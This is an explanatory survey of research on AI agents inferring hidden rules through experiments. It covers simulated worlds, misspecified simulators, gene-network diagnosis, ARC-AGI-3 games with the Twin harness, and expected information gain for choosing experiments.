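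The scoring was generous in two ways. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best counted. A model that finds all the rules in one attempt out of three, on average, therefore has about a 70% chance of appearing to have mastered that world. The scoring also ignored false rules, so a model that stated three true rules and two invented ones scored the same as a model that stated only the three true ones. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and want to penalise false rules in future. The current results are good evidence that models can find rules they have never read, but not that a scientist could rely on everything the models report.

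Jansen and colleagues made the opposite choice. DiscoveryWorld is realistic, though simplified, so that agents can apply what they already know. The sick colonists, for instance, have eaten contaminated food, and an agent that knows about contamination will think of testing it. Working scientists also start with some knowledge, but this design means that a high score may partly reflect what the agent already knew. Anyone building such an environment has to decide how much prior knowledge should help.

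An agent cannot recall the particular answer when the rule is invented, but the form of the rule may still be familiar. A straight-line relationship between two quantities is among the first things any educated guesser would try, even on an imaginary planet. Rowstron and Chadha raise a related worry that worlds designed with the help of language models might contain the sort of rule that language models find easy to guess.

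### What a simulator can't supply

A simulation can test whether an agent can infer a rule from evidence, even if the rule is invented. In DiscoveryWorld, Jansen and colleagues wanted to learn whether agents could get from density readings of crystals to a reactor formula. The formula holds only in the program they wrote, so an agent that recovers it has learned nothing about real crystals. This is the old objection that a program returns only what somebody put into it, but it doesn't undermine the test, because the agent's ability to find the formula is a fact about the agent.

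Simulators can help establish facts about nature. A physicist may use one to work out what a theory predicts in a case too complicated to calculate by hand. But if the theory is wrong, so is the prediction, and only a measurement can reveal that. A simulated world is therefore enough for measuring an ability, but establishing a fact about nature also requires a measurement of nature.

A second objection is that simulated worlds are much tidier than the real one. In DiscoveryWorld, the agent receives a list of every object near it and can teleport to important places, because agents in 2024 were poor at navigating. Every task has a solution, and the necessary instruments are available. A researcher in a real laboratory may take months to discover that an instrument is faulty or that the question has no clear answer. It also helps an agent to know that there is something to find, which Yang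 and colleagues did not tell their agents. Builders can add noise, faulty instruments and irrelevant objects, but only the kinds they think of.

That limit matters most for training. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that agents should learn from real experience. An agent that has practised only in programmed worlds has met only situations that programmers foresaw, and it may have learned habits that work only there. Real experience avoids this problem but brings back the expense, the danger and the lack of an answer key. The two can complement each other if practice in simulation shortens the time an agent needs in a laboratory, which has to be tested.

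### When the supplied simulator is wrong

Scientists often use a simulator to interpret their measurements, and no simulator includes everything. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether agents notice when their simulator leaves out something important. Each agent had to measure three properties of a plate of unknown material: how easily heat flows through it, how much heat it stores, and how fast it loses heat to the air behind it. The agent started with the results of one heating experiment and could design four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers.

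The agent also received a program that simulates heat flowing through a plain, one-piece plate. It could adjust the properties of the simulated plate until its temperatures matched the measured ones, and take those properties as its estimate. In many tasks, however, the sample differed from a plain plate in ways the agent wasn't told about. It might contain a glued joint, lose heat through its sides, radiate heat from its front, or conduct heat differently as it warmed up. In one example with a glued joint, the best match looked almost perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low. The small remaining errors were evidence of the problem, because they formed a pattern and reached about 25 times the thermometers' noise.

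For each property, the agent had to state a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges of an agent that judges its own uncertainty well should contain the truth about 95% of the time. But an agent could also achieve this with uselessly wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues used a score that rewards narrow ranges too:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

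Both quantities are on a logarithmic scale (base 10), and lower scores are better. The following examples assume a true conductivity of 0.70.

| Stated range | Contains the truth? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | no | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | no | 8.66 |

Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. When the simulator's physics was right, the current models generally did well, even if the data were weak or the program's default settings were too coarse. The table shows how often their ranges contained the true value in the 38 tasks where the simulator lacked real physics.

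| Model | Default setting | Highest reasoning setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

At default settings, seven of the nine models were often confident and wrong. The other two succeeded without giving wider ranges. Astra's typical estimate was off by about 0.2% and Opus's by about 17%, while Astra's ranges were similar to Opus's or narrower.

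Opus and Astra differed mainly in the experiments they ran. In one practice task, the material conducted heat better as it warmed up, and the task was to find its conductivity at room temperature. Opus heated the sample strongly each time and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The true value was 0.70. A straight line through Opus's two estimates, extended back to zero heating, would have given 0.71. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, which barely changed the material's temperature, and reported 0.68 to 0.72. In other tasks, it kept experiments short so that little heat could escape through the sides, or placed thermometers on either side of a joint. It found conditions in which the faulty simulator was nearly correct and relied on the data from those.

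Identifying the missing effect helped less than one might expect. Opus named it in 35% of these runs, but in those runs its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it did not name the effect. Grading only explanations would therefore have misjudged both models. Grading only predictions would have been even worse, because models could predict correctly with a wrong account of the material. When Weston and colleagues asked for a prediction of an experiment that the agent could not run, the result fell within the stated range every time for Astra and all the current Claude models.

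Advice made a limited difference. Telling the three Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong changed nothing. Describing Astra's strategy to them improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but their ranges shrank along with their errors, so the ranges contained the truth hardly more often. Much longer reasoning worked better. At their highest setting, the same three models recovered most of what they had lost, though they wrote 13 to 31 times as much. Opus did this mostly by discarding data that the simulator couldn't explain, whereas Astra had designed gentler experiments. The older and open-weight models that Weston and colleagues tested at higher settings gained little or nothing.

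These results bear only indirectly on whether skill carries over. They show that an agent can follow every procedure correctly when its simulator is right and still go badly wrong when the simulator is incomplete, as every simulator of the real world is. A high score in a world whose rules the simulator reproduces perfectly doesn't rule out this weakness. But the "real" plate was itself a simulation with richer physics, which is how Weston and colleagues knew the true values. They tested one physical problem, had no human scientists for comparison, and didn't examine whether practice in simulated worlds would help.

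### Practice in simulated worlds

Lorup trained models in simulated worlds. *Openhagen Worlds* is a set of 27 families of tasks with hidden answers, including puzzles, faulty circuits and simulated chemistry. Lorup includes a difficulty level only if scripted shortcuts mostly fail on it. The model in the main experiment had 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It attempted training tasks many times, and Lorup then trained it further on its successful attempts, later adding some successful attempts by two stronger models.

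On new tasks from the twelve puzzle families used in training, the model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. On three families that Lorup had kept out of training, it rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. The second result is more interesting for transfer, but it came from only two of the three families. The model never solved a task in the third, which was about learning automata like the box with two buttons.

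Part of the improvement came from writing moves in a form the program accepted, not from reasoning better about evidence. The share of attempts that failed because of an unaccepted form fell from 9.0% before training to 1.6% after. The drop in these failures explains most of the largest gain, from 33% to 80% on a puzzle about finding a contaminated sample by testing samples in groups. The other eleven task families improved by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

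In one family, the model experimented less after training. Some questions in this family are about how two causes act together, and the reliable way to answer them is to change the causes and see what happens. Before training, the model answered 5 of 23 such questions without intervening, using only the data it had passively observed. After training, it did so on 19 of 24. Such answers were sometimes right, so training on successful attempts may well have encouraged the habit. The success rate barely changed, but Lorup could see the shift because a simulator records every experiment.

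A separate study produced a much larger gain by training the same small model with reinforcement learning, which let it learn from failures as well as successes. Each task gave the model a laboratory's claim that some treatment works, the data behind the claim, and a budget. The model had to analyse the data, decide whether the claim held up, run a replication within the budget and give a final decision. The tasks included traps from real laboratory practice. For example, if a scientist treats whole cages of animals, the cage is the unit to count, and counting individual animals makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Training on 384 of these worlds raised the model's success rate on 30 new ones from 22.1% to 72.1%.

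The skill transferred little to other tasks. On a related task, deciding whether a new measuring instrument can replace an old one, the success rate went from 14.1% to 12.5%. When a second run devoted a third of the practice to that task, success on it rose to 32.8%, but success on replication reached only 58.3%. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the trained model's score rose from 50.1% to 60.5% because it finished more of the questions. On the questions it answered both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 64%.

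There is even less evidence from real data. Seven questions in the broader test used real data, and the model solved six before training and four afterwards. On 38 exercises that Lorup built from published replications of cancer experiments, its average score was 44.7% before training and 45.4% after, although it had reached 58.6% at an earlier stage of the same training run. These results don't show that training in simulation helped the model, and the sets are too small to show that it did harm. Lorup has set aside a further test on real replication data and has not yet looked at the result. Each study also used only one training run per method, so another run might give noticeably different figures.

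Lorup briefly describes another project, SciDisco, in which Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model in worlds with a hidden network of evidence. Their agent analyses data but doesn't choose its own experiments, so even a large gain would leave half of the skill untested.

### Published laboratory measurements

*Autonomous Science Bench* comes closer to real inquiry. Its six tasks draw on published studies of enzymes, biosensors, catalysts, chemical reactions and magnetic alloys. Five use the recorded measurements, and the sixth, on a catalyst for making propylene, uses a model fitted to data. In the alloy task, for example, an agent can pick 16 alloys from a list of 604 in each of four rounds. After each round, it sees what the original scientists measured for those alloys before choosing again. In every task, the agent can test at most 11% of the candidates.

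To pass, an agent must find enough good candidates among those it orders and write a program that predicts which of a separate set of candidates are best. Agents passed in 51 of 180 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 72%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of its attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none. Of the 129 failed attempts, 29 failed only at finding good candidates, 34 only at prediction, and 66 at both. In one attempt at the enzyme task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted better than every other model except Astra and found 195 good variants, more than the 190 required. It still failed because too many of the variants were near-copies of one another. They came from 142 distinct families, and the task required 175.

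Wen and Liu use real measurements, which, unlike data from an invented world, can include natural effects that nobody has identified. But without a simulator, they can check only predictions against the data, because they have no hidden rule against which to check an explanation. They also can't say what would have happened in an experiment that the original scientists never ran.

Prior knowledge can also still help an agent. In the alloy task, an agent that simply ordered the alloys closest to a composition recommended in the literature would have found 39 of the 60 best. In response, Wen and Liu changed the scoring so that an agent also has to explore a second region. They blocked known web sources of the answers, but they can't rule out that a model saw some of the data in training.

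Astra also came first on the invented worlds of *Unsatz*. This is only weak evidence that the same skill is used in both, since a model that is better at programming, statistics and planning would probably come first on both anyway. A stronger test would train one copy of a model in simulated worlds but not another, then give both the same unpublished problem in a working laboratory. Wen and Liu plan to connect their benchmark to a physical laboratory, which would make at least the laboratory part of this test possible.

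## Hypothesis testing and trial-and-error learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, which are numbers that are higher for better results. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward. It then adjusts its policy, the way it chooses actions, to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The aim is a policy that earns as much reward as possible in the long run.

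In its simplest form, this is trial-and-error learning. The agent keeps an estimate of what each action pays and corrects it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (reward − old estimate)

If a trial-and-error learner uses a step size of 0.1 and an action always gives a reward of 1, its estimate of that action's reward rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and gradually approaches 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. It stores only an estimated reward for each action. An agent that tests hypotheses stores a claim about how the world works, which need not mention rewards, so it then has to work out how to act on that claim.

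### The lamp with a jammed switch

The lamp with ten switches, which lights when the third and eighth are in the same position, shows the difference between trial-and-error learning and hypothesis testing. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is lit. It begins by raising all ten switches, and the lamp lights. An agent that only maximizes reward can repeat this setting forever, even though the result is consistent with all 45 possible pairs of switches.

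To learn the rule, an agent has to try other settings, and some of them will leave the lamp dark and earn no reward. Until conditions change, an agent that stopped experimenting after one attempt will have earned more rewards.

Now suppose the third switch visibly jams in the down position. Raising the other nine leaves the lamp dark. An agent that knows the rule lowers the eighth switch and relights the lamp on the first attempt. It would also know to ignore a jam in any of the eight switches that do nothing. The reward-seeker's setting no longer works. If it lowers one of the other nine switches at a time, raising each again before trying the next, it will need five attempts on average and nine at worst.

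An agent that knew only the form of the rule, that some two switches must match, could also restore the light at once by lowering all ten. But even that is knowledge of how the lamp works, which a policy of raising every switch doesn't contain. Unlike the policy, the rule also immediately gives a way to turn the lamp off if somebody wants it dark.

Trial and error is therefore sensible when only the reward matters and the world stays the same. But before the jam, both agents could light the lamp at will, so a testbed that graded only whether the lamp was lit would have given them the same score.

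### Learners between the two

Many learners fall somewhere in between. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996) describes a series of imaginary creatures. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions and repeat those that were rewarded. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, first test actions in an inner model of the world, where a bad choice can fail without harming them. A Popperian creature could deal with the jammed switch by imagining different settings until it found one that should light the lamp. These imagined tests require no real actions, but they are only as good as the inner model.

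Richard Sutton implemented this idea in 1991 in a system called Dyna. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its estimates of how much reward each action brings, along with a world model that predicts what each action will lead to. It then takes many imagined steps in the world model and learns from them as if they were real, so it needs fewer real ones. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya et al., 2026) places later systems such as MuZero and DreamerV3 in the same tradition. These systems train neural networks as their world models over many rounds of play. MuZero mastered Go and chess this way, planning with its learned model instead of the games' rules.

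A world model is closer to a claim about the world than a list of payoffs is, but it can predict well without containing the right causes. In an experiment in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a learned world model predicted the next bit of its world correctly 90.5% of the time but scored only 0.24 at identifying causal links, where 1 means finding every true link and no false ones.

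Researchers have also used rewards to teach agents to experiment. In *Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Marino, Fergus and colleagues gave an agent a statement about a small simulated world. The agent could act in the world before declaring the statement true or false, and earned a reward for answering correctly. Standard methods failed even in simple worlds. An untrained agent rarely does anything that helps test the statement, so it guesses, and the rewards for its guesses teach it little about experimenting. The agents succeeded when the researchers first rewarded them for bringing about the situations the statement described.

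In DeepMind's Alchemy, released in 2021, the agent used potions to make stones more valuable, and the hidden rules for what each potion did changed from one episode to the next. No fixed recipe could keep working, so a good agent would start each episode by finding out the current rules. Two strong reinforcement-learning agents of the time scored hardly better than a script that applied potions more or less at random.

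Both projects predate today's language-model agents and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that reinforcement learning and hypothesis testing are compatible. Reinforcement learning is a way to train an agent, and the trained agent may or may not test hypotheses in a new world. Developers also use it to train language models, so knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to tell whether it will test hypotheses. A testbed can help to determine this by separately scoring what the agent achieves and what it claims.

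### Curing an organism without a diagnosis

Researchers at the drug-discovery company Relation Therapeutics have built a testbed that does this. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, describe simulated organisms with 20 invented genes, three outside signals and three measurable traits. Each gene has a level of activity between 0 and 1, and raises or lowers the activity of other genes. The program repeatedly updates every gene until the levels settle:

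new activity = σ(β × (influence of other genes + influence of signals + the gene's own bias)) + noise

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the gene responds. The traits depend on gene activity.

In a sick organism, one component is stuck, either a gene fixed at high or low activity or a signal that is always on. Any of the 20 genes or three signals could be the stuck one, so there are 43 possible faults. The agent knows that there is exactly one.

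1. It sees the organism's traits and which of them are outside the healthy range.
2. It experiments by blocking genes, boosting them to the maximum, dampening them or switching signals on, and sees how the traits respond. It has a budget of 31 tests.
3. It names the faulty component and says how it is stuck. It can't revise this diagnosis, and isn't told whether it is right until the end.
4. Only then can it test treatments, which use up the same budget.

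Without this order, an agent could find a treatment by trial and error and work back to a diagnosis. The agent must also predict the effects of two combinations of changes it has not tried.

The main study, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models. Each model investigated 60 sick organisms, 20 at each of three difficulty levels. The table shows the results at medium difficulty. A diagnosis earned half marks if it named the right component but the wrong kind of fault.

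| Agent | Diagnosis score | Abnormal traits restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Script that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No treatment | – | 15% |

Opus restored all 20 organisms but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. For example, in a session on an easy organism, Opus blocked the genes in groups of five, found two groups that affected the abnormal trait, and then tested genes one by one. After 21 experiments, it concluded that gene G012 was stuck at high activity. It blocked G012, and every trait returned to normal. The faulty gene was actually G018, which was stuck at low activity. Blocking G012 had compensated for the fault without repairing it.

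Treatment is easier than diagnosis because an organism has only one correct diagnosis but may have several treatments that work, so a gap of this kind is not in itself evidence of bad reasoning. The script in the table restored more organisms than GPT-4.1 did by blocking each gene in turn. GPT-4o did no better than doing nothing, which appeared to work 15% of the time because the abnormal trait in three of the organisms was so close to the healthy range that noise could move it inside.

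The figures may also change, because Gogleva and colleagues have since fixed software problems that affected some results and plan to report new ones.

### Evidence that agents met but didn't use

Gogleva and colleagues found no sign within any one model's sessions that the diagnoses failed because the agents experimented too little. In sessions with more experiments than was usual for that model, 26% of diagnoses were right, compared with 29% in sessions with fewer.

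Some faults might also have been impossible to identify from the available evidence. To check this, the researchers simulated every possible fault under every permitted intervention. The true fault was identifiable in 53 of the 60 organisms. In 14 of those, it was the only fault that could have produced the initial traits. In the other 39, at least one other fault could have produced them too, but experiments could rule out every alternative.

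The agents chose experiments that could separate the true fault from a rival only slightly more often than random selection would. On organisms with a distinguishable rival fault, 24.1% of the agents' experiments could do this, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. Even so, the agents ran at least one of these decisive experiments before giving their diagnosis in 91% of the sessions. Only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were right, although the agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing the decisive evidence.

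The 91% figure overstates how close the agents were to the answer. The researchers could recognise a decisive result because they knew how the genes were connected, but the agents did not know this. A decisive result may also rule out only one rival, and organisms with rivals had 2.3 on average.

An agent can look for a stuck gene without knowing all the connections. A gene stuck at high activity should respond to blocking but not to boosting, because its activity is already at its maximum. A working gene would usually respond to both. Trying both on a suspected gene therefore helps, and the results fit this.

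| How the agent tested the true cause | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 108 | 0% |
| In one direction | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

The same pattern held for each of the seven models, but it doesn't prove that testing in both directions produced the right answers, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly.

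If a faulty signal is always on, switching it on changes nothing, which distinguishes it from a gene with similar effects. The fault was a signal in 56 sessions, and in 36 of them the agent ran this test before its diagnosis. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any marks for diagnosis, and it earned half marks.

To find out which step fails, Gogleva and colleagues cut off the records of 43 real investigations, 42 of them by Opus 4.6, just before the diagnosis. They then gave all seven models questions based on the same organisms, with less and less help.

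| What the model receives | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each fault predicts | 97% to 100% |
| A full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88% to 100% |
| A full record and two possible faults | 51% to 74% |
| A full record only | 37% to 77% |
| The organism itself, to investigate from the start | 9% to 58% |

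When told what results each fault would produce, the models could interpret a decisive result and find it in a long record. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, some scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This step is trivial for the lamp, because if switches two and five control it, it will stay dark whenever they differ. For an organism, the agent needs a working idea of how 20 genes affect one another before it can predict what a fault would look like.

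The models also had trouble recognising when a result was uninformative. If the predicted readings for both faults were nearly the same, the right answer was that the result didn't distinguish between them. The models gave this answer only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was numerically closer to the result.

This explanation of the failure is plausible but incomplete. Without a reference solver, it is unclear how often the records alone contain enough information for someone who doesn't know the network. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which leaves little room for working out how a network behaves. Qwen 3.5 was right 77% of the time with only the record, but 53% of the time with two possible faults to choose from, which should have been easier.

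The study included none of the stronger models released since, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested those two and ten others on a similar task, in which the output of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has fallen. The agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will restore it. It must explain the cause and recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

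In its first run on 54 such systems, Astra found a working fix for 50% and also explained the cause correctly for 41%. The figures were 50% and 43% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 39% and 17% for Opus 5.5. All three models still repaired more systems than they explained, but the gap was much smaller for the two GPT-6 models than for Opus. Trial and error was still competitive at repair alone. A script that ranked the controls by how closely they tracked the output, and then tested them, fixed 51% of the systems, compared with Astra's average of 53% over three runs, but it was poor at stating causes.

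*LEAF* (2026) tested language-model agents controlling robots that had failed at a task for a hidden reason. When the researchers told fresh agents the reason, Opus 5.5 completed the task in 93% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 61%. For the strongest models, the main obstacle was finding the reason rather than acting on it.

### Games with a hidden goal

The agents in these studies knew their goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 simple video games, the agent has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until it acts. Each game has several levels, which introduce new rules or combine earlier ones, and the only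 sign of success is that a level ends.

The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it.

The score depends on how many moves the agent makes compared with people who were also new to the game. For each level that the agent completes:

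level score = (human moves ÷ agent's moves)², up to a limit of 115%

The human move count comes from one of the better players, for example the third best of five who finished the level. An agent's score on a level is the square of the human's move count divided by its own, so wasted moves lower the score sharply. If the human needed 10 moves, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the sixth a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. An agent that never finishes the sixth can score at most 15/21, or about 71%, however quickly it completes the others.

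Each move in the real game reduces the score, but thinking, writing code and running simulations don't count as moves. An agent can therefore check an idea against the record of past moves without lowering its score. This favours agents that learn as much as they can from each move and makes blind trial and error a losing strategy.

An agent can finish a level quickly without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called ka59 in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves. Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but it could complete the level without testing that belief. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus kept its false theory and never recovered.

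### A program that stands in for the game

Skoutnev and colleagues built a harness called Twin that makes an agent test its ideas before it moves. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, writes its theory of the game as a Python program with two parts. One predicts the next picture of the grid from the current picture and a move. The other checks whether a picture shows that the level is won. At the start, the program predicts that no move changes anything, so the agent has to learn the actual rules by playing.

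In one game, ft09, the player clicks on coloured tiles. The steps below show how Twin deals with it.

1. **Replay.** The harness runs every recorded move through the program and compares the predicted pictures with the real ones, cell by cell. The first click in ft09 changes cells that the program said would stay the same, so the program fails.
2. **Repair.** The harness groups the errors and shows the agent the worst group. The agent rewrites the program, for example to say that a click switches a tile between two colours. The new version has to reproduce the whole record, so a repair can't break a rule that worked before. Until it does, the harness blocks all further moves.
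3. **Plan.** The harness searches inside the program for the shortest series of moves that leads to a win. It normally looks up to eight moves ahead and considers up to 20,000 positions.
4. **Act.** The agent makes the planned moves in the real game one at a time. Before each, the program predicts the result.
5. **Stop.** At the first wrong prediction, the agent abandons the plan. The surprising move joins the record as a counterexample, and the loop returns to the first step.

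Twin's method resembles L*, which learns a machine with memory by proposing a complete description and correcting it with counterexamples. Unlike L*, Twin has no oracle to check its whole program, so only the moves the agent makes in the game can reveal errors.

The same base model did very differently with different harnesses.

| How GPT-5.6 Sol played | Score |
|---|---|
| Directly | 7.8 |
| In an ordinary coding harness | 61.1 |
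| With Twin | 93.3 |

The last two figures are for the 25 public games and make the fairest comparison. The ordinary harness let the agent write and run code but didn't require it to build or check a model of the game. With this harness, the agent completed 148 of the 183 levels, compared with Twin's 179. The 7.8 comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard and probably reflects other, harder games, so the harness probably doesn't account for all of the first jump.

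The comparison also removes every part of Twin at once, so it shows that the whole package helps but not how much replaying the record, planning or stopping early each contributes. Skoutnev and colleagues wrote no game-specific rules into Twin, but they could look at the public games while developing it. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't accept scores on those games as evidence of general ability. A stronger model may also need less help. GPT-6 Astra, which tends to build compact symbolic models of the games, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on private games depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

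Twin saves moves by reasoning more about each one. It made 11,614 moves across the 25 games, about half as many as the ordinary harness, but processed nearly five times as much text per move. This trade-off helps on ARC-AGI-3, where only moves count, but would be a disadvantage if moves didn't count and computing was expensive.

A program that reproduces every past move can still mispredict the next one. For combinations of picture and move that it had not seen before, Twin predicted all 4,096 cells of the result correctly 79% of the time. Skoutnev and colleagues later tested the finished programs on moves that the agent could have made but hadn't, and 70% of the predictions were exact. In one game, wa30, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded moves but correctly predicted only 9.9% of the untried ones. The agent still completed all nine levels of wa30 in 724 moves, against 1,843 for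 the human players. It could do so because its program only had to be right, or quickly corrected, along the paths it took.

### Why goals were harder than rules

Every move, good or bad, tests the part of the program that predicts the next picture. The part that recognises a win gets much less evidence, because only the end of a level can confirm it, and levels ended just 179 times in more than 11,000 moves. Before the first win, the agent has no example of success.

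Twin therefore has to guess the goal. When the program reproduces the record but no plan leads to a win, the harness searches the program for reachable positions that look like progress, such as those where a colour disappears or a new one appears, many cells change in one small area, or the whole scene changes. The agent picks the most promising position and writes a rule for what winning might mean. The rule has to reject every picture in the record, since none of them ended the level. The agent then takes the shortest route to the chosen position.

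- The level ends, which confirms the guess.
- The agent reaches the position and the level continues. That position is not a win, and the harness never proposes it again.
- The program mispredicts a move on the way. The agent has learned something about the rules but nothing about the goal, so it repairs the program and plans a new route.

Even a confirmed guess may be too narrow or too broad. After the first win in ft09, the agent's rule described how one finished board looked, but the next board also matched the rule while still unsolved. The agent had to rewrite the rule as a condition that the tiles must satisfy.

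Twin's first guess about the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed, or 87%. This overstates its accuracy a little, because it leaves out the levels Twin never finished. Wrong guesses also wasted many more moves than wrong predictions. A wrong prediction wastes about one move, because the agent stops at once and learns what really happens. After a wrong guess, the agent can travel all the way to a useless position and learn only that it wasn't the goal. In a game called sp80, Twin predicted 92% of moves exactly but used 928 moves on the last level without finding out how to win it. The human figure for that level is 152 moves.

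In another game, sc25, careful modelling was a disadvantage. The fourth level has a hidden countdown, and Twin could test each order of moves only by making a real attempt. It used 647 moves on that level without completing it. With the same total number of moves, the agent in the ordinary harness completed five of the six levels by trial and error.

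## Choosing an informative experiment

An agent looking for a rule has to choose its next experiment, and some experiments provide more information than others. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, showed how to measure the difference. He adapted Claude Shannon's theory of communication to experiments meant for learning about the world rather than reaching a decision.

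Statisticians now call this number expected information gain. It is the amount by which an experiment should reduce the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the possible results:

EIG(*d*) = average over *y* of [*H*(θ) − *H*(θ given *y* and *d*)]

- *d* is the design of the experiment, such as a setting of the lamp's ten switches.
- *y* is the result, such as lit or dark. Each result counts in proportion to how probable the agent thinks it is.
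- θ is whatever the agent wants to know, such as which two switches control the lamp.
- *H* is entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If the hypotheses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them, in bits. For *n* equally likely hypotheses, this comes to log₂ *n*.

### Bits from a lamp

The lamp lights when its two controlling switches are in the same position. With 45 equally likely pairs, the agent starts with log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits of uncertainty. Suppose it raises one switch and leaves nine down. The lamp will be dark for the 9 pairs that include the raised switch and lit for the other 36.

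- A lit lamp has a probability of 0.8 and leaves 36 pairs, or 5.17 bits.
- A dark lamp has a probability of 0.2 and leaves 9 pairs, or 3.17 bits.

The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.8 × 5.17 + 0.2 × 3.17 = 4.77 bits, so the expected gain is 0.72 bits. A dark lamp would reduce the uncertainty by 2.32 bits, but the agent will probably see a lit one, which would reduce it by only 0.32.

The expected gain is easier to calculate when a test has two possible results and no noise. If *p* is the probability that the lamp lights, the expected gain is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Its maximum is one bit, when both results are equally likely.

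| Switches up and down | Pairs that would light the lamp | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 45 of 45 | 0 |
| 1 and 9 | 36 of 45 | 0.72 |
| 2 and 8 | 29 of 45 | 0.94 |
| 3 and 7 | 24 of 45 | 0.997 |
| 4 and 6 | 21 of 45 | 0.997 |
| 5 and 5 | 20 of 45 | 0.991 |

The best setting divides the pairs as evenly as possible, which splitting the switches five and five does not quite do. Noise lowers all these values. If the lamp gave a false reading one time in ten, even the best setting would provide about 0.53 bits.

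The best second experiment depends on the result of the first. Suppose the agent starts by raising switches 1, 2 and 3. If the lamp is dark, one controlling switch is among those three and the other is among the remaining seven, which leaves 3 × 7 = 21 possible pairs. Raising switches 1, 4, 5 and 6 next splits these into groups of 11 and 10. If the lamp is lit, the controlling switches are either both among the three or both among the seven, which leaves 24 pairs. Raising switches 1, 4 and 5 next splits these into two groups of 12. Raising switch 1 alone would give an expected 0.92 bits of information after a dark lamp but only 0.41 after a lit one.

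These calculations depend on the agent's list of hypotheses and the probabilities it gives them. A student in Wason's 2-4-6 task who is certain that the rule is "add two" has no uncertainty left to reduce, so by this measure no triple is worth trying. Expected information gain can help an agent choose between the hypotheses it has, but it can't generate new ones.

### Trying cases that fit the hypothesis

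People rarely do such calculations. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people usually follow a positive test strategy, trying cases that should obey the rule if their hypothesis is right. A negative test tries a case that should break the rule if the hypothesis is right. The overlap between the hypothesis and the hidden rule determines which kind of test can expose a mistake. In the table, the hypothesis is "add two each time".

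| Hidden rule | Can a positive test refute "add two"? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes, for example 2, 4, 7 |
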